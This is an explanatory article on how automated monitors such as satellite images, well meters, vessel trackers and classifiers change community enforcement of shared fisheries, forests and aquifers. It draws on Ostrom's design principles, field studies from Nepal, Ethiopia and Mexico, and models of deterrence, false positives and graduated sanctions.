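# How automated monitoring changes community enforcement of shared resources

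## Shared resources, community enforcement and automated monitors

Many fisheries, forests, pastures and aquifers have no single owner and are used by hundreds or thousands of people. In many places, the users make their own rules about who may take what. In community enforcement, the users, or people answerable to them, detect, judge and punish breaches of those rules. A local monitor is a person who checks resource use and is either a user or answerable to the users. Over the past three decades, machines have done a growing share of the checking. An automated monitor is a device or program that records or classifies resource use without a person present, such as a satellite system, a meter on a well, a tracker on a boat or a camera above its deck.

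In an association of farmers who pump from one aquifer, each member may have a yearly allowance of water. For a long time, such an association could find out who exceeded the allowance only by sending someone to look or waiting for a neighbour to complain. It can now obtain satellite images of every irrigated field every few days, as the irrigators' association of La Mancha Oriental in Spain does. The images may make the association better at the job its members set it up to do. They may also give members less reason to watch their neighbours, come to meetings or regard the limit as their own. An official in a distant office can also read the same images without any association. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and much depends on how the association enforced its limits before it had the images.

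### Overuse, and who enforces the limit

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to exclude people from using and where one person's use leaves less for others. Elinor Ostrom gave the standard account in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Its second chapter, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, distinguishes the resource system from the units that people take out of it. For example, an aquifer is a stock, and the cubic meters that farmers pump from it each year are a flow. The stock lasts as long as average withdrawals do not exceed average replenishment. It is hard to exclude people from an aquifer because it is large. A weather forecast is also available to people who didn't help pay for it, but one person's use of a forecast leaves no less for others, whereas water used on one farmer's field cannot also go onto another's.

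The overuse problem follows from these two properties. Ostrom illustrates it with two herders who share a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals. Each herder can either keep to half that number or graze as many animals as is profitable. The table shows one herder's profit.

| | Other herder keeps the limit | Other herder overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the limit | 10 | −1 |
| Overgrazes | 11 | 0 |

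A herder earns one unit more by overgrazing, whatever the neighbour does (11 instead of 10 if the neighbour holds back, 0 instead of −1 if the neighbour overgrazes). Both herders therefore overgraze and earn nothing, although each could have earned 10 if both had held back. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this logic famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons", and many readers concluded that a government must step in.

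Ostrom put that remedy into the same game. Suppose an agency fines every overgrazer 2 units and never makes a mistake. A herder whose neighbour keeps the limit now gets 9 by overgrazing and 10 by keeping the limit, so both keep it. Now suppose the agency fines only 70 per cent of overgrazers and wrongly fines 30 per cent of herders who kept the limit. The average fine is then 1.4 units for overgrazing and 0.6 for keeping the limit. If the neighbour keeps the limit, a herder gets 9.6 by overgrazing and 9.4 by keeping it. If the neighbour overgrazes, the herder gets −1.4 by overgrazing and −1.6 by keeping the limit. Both herders overgraze again, and each ends with −1.4, which is worse than having no agency. Because overgrazing gains a herder one unit, a fine of 2 deters it only if the percentage of overgrazers fined is more than 50 points higher than the percentage of careful herders fined.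 Here the gap is 40 points. An agency that is equally accurate with both groups has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

Ostrom's alternative is a contract. The herders agree on how to divide the meadow and share the cost of an enforcer, and nothing takes effect unless both consent. If the terms rest on bad information or the enforcer charges too much, either herder can refuse, so neither can end up worse off than with no agreement. Ostrom acknowledged that this can fail, since herders can misjudge the meadow and their monitoring can break down. But her argument depends heavily on users having better information than a distant official, and satellites and meters narrow that gap. If an agency can remotely identify who overpumped groundwater, with few errors, the case for leaving enforcement to users has to rest on other grounds.

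### Ostrom's eight design principles

Some of those grounds come from her study of institutions that had lasted for generations, among them Swiss and Japanese mountain commons and irrigation communities in Spain and the Philippines. She first looked for specific rules that the successful cases shared. As she recalls in her chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she found none, and only after weeks of rereading did she look for regularities at a more general level. She then checked whether the failed cases lacked them. She called the results design principles, though she did not suppose that the irrigators and fishers had them in mind. In brief they are:

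1. Boundaries: it is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. Proportion: the amount a user may take suits local conditions and bears some relation to the labour, materials or money that the user puts in.
3. Collective choice: most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: those who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
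5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the breach.
6. Conflict resolution: users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Recognition: governments do not challenge the users' right to organise.
8. Nesting: in large systems, small units sit inside larger ones, as the farmers on one side canal sit inside the body that runs the whole canal.

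Monitoring is puzzling because the monitor does the work of watching while everybody benefits. By the logic of the herder game, nobody should volunteer. Ostrom argues that the rules themselves can make watching easy. Where irrigators take water in turns, the next farmer is already waiting at the gate and will object if the current one runs over time. In the inshore fishery of Alanya, Turkey, fishers draw lots for named sites and move one site along each day, so anyone who takes a better spot will meet the fisher assigned to it that day. Some communities also pay monitors, as in the Spanish irrigation systems, where guards kept part of the fines. Users elsewhere pay official monitors from a shared fund or take turns doing the job.

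A less obvious benefit of monitoring is that it shows the monitor whether others are complying. Most people who keep the rules in such settings are conditional cooperators, who comply as long as enough others do. Ostrom distinguished them from "rational egoists" and "willing punishers" in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000). A farmer who walks the canal and finds no cheating learns that it is safe to keep complying. An automated monitor can send the same information to every member at once, which should reassure conditional cooperators but also removes one of the private reasons for walking the canal.

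Information is one reason for monitors to answer to the users rather than to a ministry, as the game showed. An agency must also hire its monitors and make sure they work, whereas users who are on the canal every day can see whether the guard is there and dismiss a lazy one. Finally, monitors from the community know the people concerned, which helps because the right response to a breach depends on whether it came from greed, a misunderstanding or a bad year.

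This last point helps explain why the first penalty is light. Ostrom had spent fifteen years studying the police, and in the economics of crime a penalty must outweigh the gain from the offence after allowing for the chance of escape. If a farmer gains 100 from stolen water and the guard catches one theft in ten, the fine has to exceed 1,000. The first fines in the long-lived commons were far lower, and often too small to affect the calculation at all. She came to see the first sanction mainly as information. The offender learns that somebody noticed, and therefore that somebody would notice others as well, which reassures people who cooperate on condition that others do. A token penalty also shows that the community still trusts the offender. In *Governing the Commons*, she argued that a heavy fine on someone in unusual difficulty can cause resentment and make that person less willing to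 comply afterwards. Ignoring the breach is also risky, since others may take it as a sign that the rules no longer hold. People who keep offending face steeper penalties, up to banishment.

This reasoning assumes that a small penalty comes reliably and from people whose opinion matters to the offender. A small fine mailed by an unknown office may formally satisfy the principle but carry very little of that meaning.

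### The four steps of enforcement

To enforce a rule, someone must detect a breach, attribute it to a person, judge whether it deserves a penalty, and apply the sanction. In a small community, one neighbour may do all four steps in a minute, which makes them hard to tell apart. Automated monitors separate the steps, because most of them detect breaches well, help with attribution, and contribute little to judgment or sanctions.

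| Automated monitor | What it detects | How it attributes | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Growing or irrigated ground, often the crop | Only with a map of who farms each plot | Estimating water use, hearing the farmer, fining |
| Well meters | Volume through one pump | By the well's registered user | Finding tampering and unmetered wells, judging, fining |
| Vessel trackers | Position, course and speed | By the boat's registration | Deciding whether the boat was fishing, judging, fining |
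| Boat cameras | Catch, gear and discards on deck | By the boat, sometimes the crew member | Reviewing footage, judging, fining |
| Software classifiers | Probable breaches in images, tracks or text | By the boat, plot or account on the record | Setting the threshold, checking flags, hearing appeals |

Satellite monitoring is a form of remote sensing, which measures conditions on the ground or at sea from satellites or aircraft. Healthy leaves reflect much near-infrared light and little red light, and a standard index compares the two. Tracking the index through the season gives a curve for each field, and the curves differ between crops. Hoogesteger (2025) explains in *The co-evolution of collective groundwater management* that crop type and area are a good proxy for the water pumped from wells, which images don't show, in dry regions where some crops grow almost entirely on irrigation,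 and that land ownership data are needed to tell whose crops they are. The estimate is weaker where rain supplies part of the crops' water.

A meter directly measures the volume pumped from a known well, but it is within the farmer's reach. Hoogesteger describes users around the world who tamper with meters, disable them or route water around them, and agencies that lack the staff to check. Often there is no meter. According to Colorado State University's *Management-scale groundwater solutions from space*, most of the world does not measure how much groundwater people pump, and estimates often differ by a factor of two.

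The division of labour is similar at sea. A tracker records a boat's position and speed. The track shows immediately when a boat enters a closed area, but slow movement there may mean fishing or engine trouble, and the track doesn't show the catch. Electronic monitoring uses cameras and sensors on the boat, and people or programs review the records ashore. It supplies the missing information, but only for what happens in view of the cameras. Most of the cost comes from the hours of review.

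Software classifiers work on records from other devices, or on text and images that people post online. Online communities also defend something shared against misuse by individuals. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) applies Ostrom's eight principles to the volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and try to keep faulty or malicious code out of it. A classifier gives each item a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it raises a flag. The choice matters a good deal when few people cheat. If 20 of an association's 1,000 members overpump, a program that flags all 20 and 5 per cent of the others produces 69 flags. Of these, 49 are false positives, so a community that fined everyone on the list would mostly punish people who had broken no rule.

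When a program acts on its own flags, for instance by deleting a post, detection, judgement and sanction become a single step unless the author appeals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much judgement the rule requires. Ostrom gives the example of a rule that every irrigator must send one individual for one day to clean the canal. Someone has to decide whether a child or a man over seventy counts, and whether four hours of work is a day. Judgement can also mean deciding not to enforce a rule. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka took more wood from the commons than the rules allowed. Inspectors who saw it kept quiet, out of sympathy and because they thought the trouble would pass. An automatic record of every tree would have made it much harder for them to do so.

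### Four outcomes that look alike

When a community adopts an automated monitor, four things can follow, alone or mixed together.

In the hopeful outcome, enforcement becomes stronger. Users, or people accountable to them, find and deal with more real breaches than before while still judging the cases, and overuse declines.

Motivational crowding out is a loss of people's own willingness to cooperate, caused by outside payment, control or punishment. For example, a farmer who used to limit pumping out of fairness to the neighbours may, once meters are installed, obey the limit only where there is a meter and pump freely from a well without one. In *Crowding out Citizenship* (2000), Ostrom objected to policy that presumes outside authorities must solve every problem of cooperation, because it relies on a single model of people as self-interested and leaves out motives such as fairness.

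Task substitution means that paid or automated monitors take over work that members used to do together. A farmer may feel as bound by the rules as ever, but the night patrol has stopped because nobody needs it. Members therefore no longer learn about their neighbours' circumstances on patrol or get practice in settling quarrels while they are small. From outside, this can look just like crowding out, since in both cases people watch one another less. The difference shows where the device does not reach, or after someone switches it off. Members who are still willing but have lost the task should keep the rules, and could resume the patrol if they remember how, while members who have lost the motive will break the rules as soon as they safely can.

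The remaining possibility is that control passes to the state. An agency holds the records, sets the thresholds and decides the cases, leaving the users' association with no important decisions to make. Under co-management, by contrast, users and the state share rule-making and enforcement. Control can pass to the state without any change in what members feel or how they behave. The evidence to look for is legal and administrative, namely who owns the data, who can open a case and who hears appeals.

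The condition of a resource is not enough to tell whether automated monitoring has strengthened the community association, led an agency to replace it, or left people unwilling to comply on their own. A water table can recover in the first two cases, and in the third it can recover for a while as long as the meters work. Counts of breaches are also ambiguous, because a better detector finds more of them even when behaviour has not changed. To tell these outcomes apart, a study needs independent measures of compliance, including some from places the device does not cover, and evidence of who still patrols and who decides the cases.

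## Field studies of local monitors and graduated sanctions

Mountain villages enforced limits on shared pasture without any devices. In Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, families owned their fields and shared the high summer pasture. A rule written down in 1517 barred citizens from sending up more cows than they could feed through the winter. Ostrom (1990), drawing on the anthropologist Robert Netting, explains why this rule was easy to enforce. Herdsmen took all the cows up, and the village already had to count them immediately because the number each family sent determined its share of the summer's cheese. The local official who fined owners for exceeding their quota kept half the money.

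Törbel managed its timber in a similar way. The village forester marked the trees that were ready, and teams of households felled them, stacked the logs in roughly equal piles, and drew lots for the piles. Nobody could cut trees at any other time. Because the households worked together, the village hardly needed anyone to check on them.

The Japanese villages that Margaret McKean studied had to devote more resources to monitoring. They closed the common mountain land except on set dates, so anyone found there at other times was plainly breaking the rules. Most of the villages hired "detectives" who patrolled daily on horseback in pairs. In some places this was among the most prestigious jobs a young man could have, and in others all the eligible men took turns. One village had no detectives and let anybody report a violation.

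Detectives settled occasional offences on the spot by demanding cash and sake for their own entertainment. The villagers thought this perfectly proper, though it would be called a bribe in a distant agency. Offenders also lost their harvest, tools and horses, and had to pay the village a fine to get the tools and horses back. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on the offender's record. A camera on the mountain path could have replaced much of the patrol, because a person's presence there was enough to prove a breach. Where every man took a turn on patrol, a camera would also have taken away their shared experience of enforcing the rules.

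Ostrom had too few cases, lasting or failed, to show how often her design principles go with success.

### The design principles in 77 cases

Two decades later, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 studies published since her book and took 77 cases from the more detailed ones. For each case they recorded whether its author reported successful long-term management or a clear failure, and whether each design principle was present. Many studies lacked enough information, so the number of usable cases varies by principle. The table gives their counts for monitoring and sanctions.

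| Condition | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties are graduated | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |

Ten communities failed despite having monitors, but only one failed among those whose monitors were users or answered to them. This was the strongest association that Cox and colleagues found for any of the principles. They illustrate it with two forests in the hills of Nepal. In one, the users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no part in supervising them, and people were starting to take too much from the forest by the end of the study. For satellite monitoring, the nearest equivalent is whether the people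 who hold the records answer to the users.

Graduated sanctions did less well, though communities that had them still succeeded more often. Whether anyone applies them seems to matter. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated penalties on paper, but only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest well. Some critics doubt that communities with strong social ties need penalties at all. In the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe, Frances Cleaver found that people preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus over water. The village that seemed to manage its water best also stood out for its other joint activities and frequent social occasions.

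These counts deserve some caution. Only 38 of the 77 cases had enough information on both the outcome and whether monitors answered to users. When the reviewers and a case's author disagreed, the reviewers followed the author, and an author who sees a thriving forest may be inclined to describe its guards as accountable. Most of the 91 studies also explicitly evaluated Ostrom's principles, and the reviewers searched for them partly in the library of the Indiana University institute where she and her colleagues had built their own database of cases.

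### Comparing forests by the same method

One way around this problem is to send researchers to many places with the same questionnaire. The International Forestry Resources and Institutions programme has done so since the 1990s, and several of the best-known studies of local enforcement use its data. *The importance of rule enforcement to local level forest management*, by Gibson, Williams and Ostrom, reports a preliminary test on 172 groups of forest users and argues that regular monitoring and sanctioning is necessary for success, whatever the users or the resource are like. The table above comes close to supporting this claim, since only 3 of 35 successful communities had no monitors. But those three suggest that monitors are not strictly necessary, and the ten failures show that they are not sufficient.

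Chhatre and Agrawal (2008), in *Forest commons and local enforcement*, used the same programme's data to estimate how the chance that a forest degraded, regenerated or stayed the same varied with local enforcement, which they scored from 0 (none) to 5 (strict). Local users, forest guards and forestry specialists had assessed how the condition of 152 forests in nine countries changed over five years. About 47 per cent had degraded, 37 per cent had regenerated and the rest had stayed the same. The estimates came from a statistical model that held other factors at their typical values. The model classified nearly 70 per cent of the forests correctly, compared with 47 per cent for guessing "degraded" every time.

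Enforcement mattered most where pressure on the forest was high. Among forests that supplied much of the users' firewood, the estimated chance of regeneration was above 60 per cent with strict enforcement and below 20 per cent with none. With medium enforcement, the estimated chance was about 25 per cent if users did nothing to improve the forest and more than 50 per cent if they planted saplings or cleared debris. This fits the idea that patrols are only one part of what keeps a community working together, though people who plant trees may also be better organised in general.

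Larger forests were more likely to degrade. Chhatre and Agrawal attribute this to the difficulty of monitoring them, since the largest covered more than 5,000 hectares, too much for a small group of users to watch closely. Satellites have an advantage here because monitoring another 5,000 hectares adds little to the cost.

However, the enforcement score is labeled "level of successful enforcement" on the graph's axis. If the scorers judged success partly by looking at the trees, some of the link between enforcement and forest condition comes from how the researchers measured enforcement.

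### Whether monitoring is a cause or a result

Even with perfect scores, it would be unclear whether guards keep forests healthy. A forest may have healthy trees because of its guards, or its users may already have trusted one another enough to pay for guards. In the second case, the guards are a sign of cooperation, and adding them elsewhere might achieve little.

There is evidence that communities are more likely to monitor a forest when they have harvest rights in it or designed its rules themselves. *Monitoring and sanctioning in the commons* (Coleman and Steed, 2009) covers 100 forests in 14 countries and jointly estimates whether the local community monitored and sanctioned and whether outside government agents did. A right to harvest part of the forest was an important predictor of local monitoring, while the number of aid agencies and non-governmental organisations predicted outside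 monitoring. *Drivers of compliance monitoring in forest commons* compares 15 possible influences across 177 forest user groups and finds that groups were more likely to organise their own monitoring when they had designed the rules themselves. Harvest rights and locally designed rules could each also improve a forest directly, and a simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored forests would wrongly attribute that improvement to monitoring.

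The bias can also run the other way and make guards look harmful. In an analysis of 95 community-managed forests in India, which Cox and colleagues describe, Agrawal and Chhatre found that forests with a guard were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers hired guards and imposed fines more often when their forest was already in poor condition.

The most careful attempt so far to separate these explanations without an experiment comes from Ethiopia. From 2000, the Oromia state government gave groups of 18 to 30 households property rights over blocks of forest in the Bale Mountains, where grazing cattle had eaten most of the young trees. Rustagi studied 51 of these groups in *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management*. The programme's 2005 count found barely 13 young trees per hectare in some groups' forests and more than 165 in others. Just under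 half of the groups had banned grazing for two to five months a year, and members patrolled to enforce the ban. A first offence brought a warning, the second and third a fine for each animal, and the fourth could mean expulsion. The group leader decided the penalty at a meeting after consulting the members.

To find out which groups had many conditional cooperators, Rustagi also had 709 members play a game in anonymous pairs. Each player received 6 birr, about a day's wage, and could put any of it into a common pot. He increased the pot by half and split it equally between them. Each player got back only 0.75 birr for each birr they contributed, so a selfish player would put in nothing. But if both put in everything, each would end with 9 birr. Players stated how much they would contribute for each amount their partner might put in. Conditional cooperators raised their contribution as the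 partner's rose, and free riders put in nothing whatever the partner contributed.

Groups with few conditional cooperators and no grazing ban had about 48 young trees per hectare. Groups with many conditional cooperators but no ban did no better. Groups with a ban but few conditional cooperators had about 15 more trees, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the combination had a statistically significant effect, estimated at 35 trees per hectare. This appears to be because somebody has to enforce the ban. Conditional cooperators in groups with a ban spent twice as much time patrolling as those in groups without one, and they thought that people who damaged the forest were almost certain to be punished. A device that detects cattle would help such a group find offenders, but the group would still need members willing to call the meeting.

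None of this was randomly assigned, so other factors could explain the results. Rustagi found, for example, that groups with more conditional cooperators were also more likely to have grazing bans, but both were more common near local markets, and the link between them vanished once he controlled for distance to a market. To check whether hidden causes also explained the healthier forests, he looked at which trees had grown back, since cattle eat young broadleaf trees and avoid conifers. The combination of bans and conditional cooperators was associated with more young broadleaf trees, especially *Hagenia abyssinica*, which cattle particularly like, but not with any difference in conifers. Better soil or richer villagers would probably have helped the conifers too, so it is hard to believe that the bans had no effect. We still don't know how the same groups would have done if someone had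 imposed patrols on them. Finding out requires assigning monitoring at random, which several teams have since done.

### Divers without legal backing

All of these studies look mainly at how communities deal with their own members. A cooperative of 22 commercial divers in Puerto Peñasco, a Mexican port on the north-eastern shore of the Gulf of California, had largely managed to control its own members' fishing. In 2002 the divers closed about 30 per cent of their fishing grounds to protect rock scallops and black murex snails, without waiting for the government to recognise the reserves. These lay partly along the coast near the port and partly around San Jorge Island, farther out. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) describes what happened next. Cudney-Bueno had worked with the divers since 1997 and helped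 to organise their meetings, so the account is detailed and perhaps sympathetic to them.

The cooperative could confiscate boats or expel members, but it seldom did. Usually someone mentioned a breach at a meeting without naming the culprit, who assumed that at least one other person in the room knew. This tact made sense, because when the researchers asked whether it was worse to be known as a cheater or as an accuser, practically none of the divers could choose. If a direct accusation was necessary, an older and respected diver made it. Over two years and at least 2,000 fishing trips, the researchers confirmed 13 cases of poaching. A camera on each boat would have spared the divers from having to accuse one another, but it would also have made it much harder to raise a breach without naming the person responsible.

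The divers took part in the underwater surveys of the reserves. Rumours of poaching were common and often false, and members who had surveyed a site could tell the others at meetings that it was intact. They could also report that the density of young murex snails in the fished areas had more than tripled within two years.

News of this abundance spread along the coast, and in 2004 boats from more than 300 kilometres away began to fish at the island. The divers confronted the crews at least three times but had no legal right to make them leave. The navy and the local fisheries office had earlier helped the divers to patrol, but only because they got on well with the officials. By then the government had replaced the head of that office, who was a local man, and the help had stopped. The divers who knew the island best decided to fish it before the outsiders took everything. Mollusc numbers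 there halved in a month. In less than two months, every member of the cooperative had fished in a reserve at least once, including the coastal reserves that no outsider had touched.

Better detection would have changed very little here. The divers knew who was at the island, and a vessel tracker could only have confirmed it. They needed someone with the authority to remove the boats. The episode also shows how quickly conditional cooperation can break down. Before the outsiders came, fewer than 10 per cent of members were known to have broken the fishing bans, and within six months more than 90 per cent had. The friendships that had made shame effective now made enforcement harder, because people who had broken the rules themselves did not want to accuse friends and relatives. Some leading members stayed away from meetings to avoid particular people, and only one of the next six meetings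 had enough members present to take decisions.

Imbo, Wehn and Irvine (2026), in *Determinants of Community Participation in Collective Management of Natural Resources*, reviewed 61 articles on sub-Saharan Africa and found both problems elsewhere. In Kenya's Lake Victoria fisheries, obligations to kin weakened compliance with formal rules. In two rangeland areas of Ethiopia, unclear land rights left community institutions unable to enforce their rules, and outsiders moved in. Two conservation areas in Ghana did better, with steady local monitoring and fines in proportion to the offence.

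Cudney-Bueno and Basurto blame the collapse on lack of government recognition, a change of officials and the arrival of the outsiders, but say they cannot tell how much each contributed. Later events suggest that recognition mattered. In 2006 the Mexican government gave the cooperative exclusive rights to the rock scallops on its old grounds, under a plan with closed seasons, closed areas and catch limits. The divers went back to surveying the reefs, wrote new rules for the cooperative and began meeting at full quorum again.

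## What models predict when detection becomes cheaper and more accurate

Many associations may fine their members but seldom find out whom to fine, unlike the divers of Puerto Peñasco, who knew who was fishing their reserves but lacked the authority to stop them. In economists' standard model of deterrence, the expected fine must exceed the gain from a breach. This condition is written pF > G, where p is the probability of detection, F the fine and G what the breach is worth to the person who commits it. If a farmer gains 1,000 by pumping over quota and guards on foot catch 2 per cent of such breaches, the fine has to exceed 50,000. If satellite images raise the chance of detection to 50 per cent, any fine above 2,000 is enough.

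Better detection therefore makes light sanctions workable. Few farmers could pay 50,000, and their neighbours would probably be reluctant to demand it. Such a fine would also bankrupt a small farm but have little effect on a large one. *Optimal Enforcement with Heterogeneous Private Costs of Punishment* argues that when the same penalty deters some people too much and others too little, raising the chance of detection can be better than imposing large fines.

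In the formula, only the product of p and F matters. This remains true when Chen and Szolnoki (2018) add a stock that grows back, in *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game*. Each user may take a share that shrinks as the stock does, and violators take 50 per cent more than their share. With a moderate growth rate and a detection probability of 0.5, everyone ends up complying and the stock settles at about 17 per cent of its natural maximum. With a probability of 0.05 and the same fine, their formulas give 84 per cent compliance and a stock at 10 per cent of the maximum. Cheating stops spreading there only because the stock is so small that the extra take is worth no more than the expected fine. When they halve the growth rate, the stock runs out even though everybody complies, because the legal shares add up to more than the resource can replace,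 and even perfect detection cannot prevent this.

### False positives

The deterrence formula assumes that enforcers never fine an innocent person. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) point out that in the standard model, as in the herders' game, wrongful penalties weaken deterrence just as missed breaches do. If enforcers wrongly fine rule-keepers with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F > G. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, deterring a breach worth 1,000 requires a fine above 1,250. That is still a light fine, so this detector looks excellent on deterrence alone.

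A detector that classifies 90 per cent of members correctly can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 50 of an association's 1,000 members break the quota. The detector flags 45 of them, and also 95 of the 950 who kept to it, so only 32 per cent of its flags are correct. The association could act only on a second flag, but how much this helps depends on why the detector makes mistakes.

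| When the association acts | Violators | Rule-keepers | Share of cases that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one flag | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| After two flags with independent errors | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| After two flags when the same errors recur | 45 | 95 | 32% |

If errors are independent, waiting for the second flag does not weaken deterrence in this example. The chance of a penalty falls from 90 to 81 per cent for violators and from 10 to 1 per cent for rule-keepers, so the gap stays at 80 points and the same fine of 1,250 is enough. Waiting also prevents nine in ten wrongful penalties. But penalties come later, and the second image will miss a farmer who overpumped only once.

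Errors in remote sensing are often not independent. If the software mistakes one crop for another, or the map assigns a plot to the wrong farmer, the same mistake will recur with next week's image. The second check therefore has to be one that fails for different reasons, such as a field visit or a look at the pump's electricity bill. Even a poor detector helps inspectors find many more violators per field visit. If they visit all 140 flagged farms, they can find 45 violators, compared with about seven if they visit 140 farms at random.

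Flags also become less reliable as enforcement succeeds. If the number of violators falls from 50 to 10, the same detector produces 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so only 8 per cent are correct. An association that switched from visits to automatic fines because the system was working well would be doing so when its flags were least reliable.

A warning is a sensible response to a single flag, since it does little harm to an innocent member and gives a guilty one a reason to stop. Appeals let farmers add what they know about their fields, provided they can see the evidence and the hearing costs less than the fine. Appeals can also expose recurring errors. If the software misreads every field of one crop, one successful appeal is enough to find the mistake and clear the other farmers. Requiring several members to agree on a punishment offers less protection if they all rely on the same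 faulty record. In the laboratory game of *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, this requirement did not raise cooperation when the information was unreliable.

### When penalties should rise

Game theorists have long known that people who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to end it. Under the harshest version of this threat, grim trigger, everyone stops cooperating for good after one breach. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) explains that this strategy is fragile when information is imperfect, because a single false positive ends cooperation permanently. Suppose all 1,000 members of a community comply, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged each season. The chance of at least one false flag in the first season would be about 63 per cent.

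Graduated sanctions leave room to correct mistakes. In the usual formal version, the penalty rises with the number of past breaches. In the example above, 95 people who had kept the rules would get a warning after the first round. If errors were independent from round to round, about ten of them would face the next penalty and one the penalty after that. The corresponding numbers of violators would be 45, 40 and 36. But if the system wrongly flagged the same people every round, all 95 would eventually face the association's heaviest penalties. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) suggests letting old breaches count for less over time. This helps a farmer who had one false reading, but not one whose field the software misreads every year.

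The basic deterrence model gives no reason for penalties to rise with the offender's record. Miceli (2012) notes in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* that, in this model, a penalty equal to the harm done should deter the right people whether or not they have offended before. His explanation for escalating penalties starts from the enforcers' uncertainty about how much offenders gain. That explanation fits a farming community quite well, because a neighbour who overpumps again after a warning may gain more from it than anyone had assumed.

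Penalties can also rise with the size of the offence. Iwasa and Lee (2013) modelled such fines in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. According to *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020), these fines can maximise the sum of everybody's payoffs. As the earlier paper's title indicates, this result depends on people being different from one another. Iwasa and Lee's model is static, so strategies do not spread or die out over time, and it assumes that punishing people costs nothing.

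An example with invented numbers, separate from their model, shows why differences between farmers could matter. Suppose each unit of water pumped over quota costs the other farmers 60. A farmer with healthy crops would gain 40 from the first extra unit and 30 from the second, while a farmer with a dying orchard would gain 100 and 50. The group does best if the orchard owner takes one extra unit and the other farmer takes none, for a net gain of 40. No flat fine achieves this, because the fine is the same for one extra unit or two. If the fine is between 70 and 150, the orchard owner pays it and takes both units, and the net gain is only 30. Above 150, nobody takes extra and the orchard dies. A fine of 60 per unit produces the best outcome. If every farmer had a dying orchard, the association could raise the quota by one unit, and a flat fine would work just as well.

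To charge by the unit, the association needs to know how much each person took. A meter records this, but a guard who hears a pump at night can't tell the amount. So cheaper measurement makes this kind of graduated fine much more practical. The assumption that punishment is free is harder to accept, because the association still has to pay for visits and hearings.

Other models disagree on when penalties should rise. Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, found that graduated punishment works better when people are matched at random, and strict punishment when they interact mainly with neighbours. A village where people have dealt with the same neighbours for decades is closer to the second setting, yet the long-lived commons that Ostrom studied started with light penalties. In another simulation, *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in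 spatial public goods games* (2025), the fine needed to end free-riding was about 15 per cent lower when punishers became harsher inside cooperative groups than when they did so inside uncooperative ones. Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, had a simulated planner search for good policies. It arrived at graduated fines only under some assumptions about how users learn, and draconian sanctions emerged when the fines were redistributed. The last result may matter to an association that shares out the money from automatic fines.

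### Who does the watching

Theorists call monitoring a second-order public good because it is a shared benefit that protects another, the restraint of users. Suppose a night patrol costs the member who does it 20 and saves the 100 members of an association 500 worth of water, or 5 each. No selfish member would volunteer, although the group would gain 480. A satellite service that did the same job for 100 would cost each member 1. Members would still prefer others to pay, but the association would only have to collect a small levy instead of finding someone to walk the canal every night. This advantage grows with the size of the group. Itao and Kaneko (2025) start from the observation that mutual monitoring becomes prohibitively costly in large populations. Twenty people form 190 pairs who might watch each other, and 1,000 form almost half a million.

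Couto and colleagues studied how an institution for punishing free riders can survive if people must volunteer to fund it. In their simulations, groups risked a shared loss if too few members contributed, and some contributors also paid a tax so that the institution could fine free riders. The fine and the tax either stayed constant or rose with the number of free riders. When the risk of loss was low, groups with rising fines and taxes succeeded more than three times as often as groups with constant ones. Rising fines alone brought in more contributors but hardly any more taxpayers. The institution lasted when the tax also varied with the number of free riders, because taxpayers owed very little once most people were cooperating.

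A satellite subscription costs the same however many people break the rules. The cost of visits and hearings falls as breaches become rarer, but never below the cost of checking false alarms.

Monitors may also take bribes. *Games of Corruption* (Lee, Sigmund and colleagues, 2014) models pairs of loggers who can hire an enforcer. Conditional cooperators log legally only if their partner also agrees to pay for one. Honest enforcers fine illegal loggers, and corrupt ones accept a bribe instead. Legal logging spreads when the share of honest enforcers exceeds (c − B)/(A − B), where c is the cost of logging legally, B the bribe and A the fine. If c is 10, B is 2 and A is 18, more than half of the enforcers have to be honest. Below that share, loggers eventually stop hiring enforcers. From 100 random starting points, the simulation ended in legal logging 72 times and in illegal logging 28 times.

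Cameras that nobody can bribe would, in effect, raise the share of honest enforcers. The people who review the footage could still be corrupt, and members may check on them less if they believe the cameras have solved the problem. Lee, Iwasa and colleagues (2019), in *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption*, found that corruption breaks out because people are tempted to skip monitoring an institution and take its integrity for granted.

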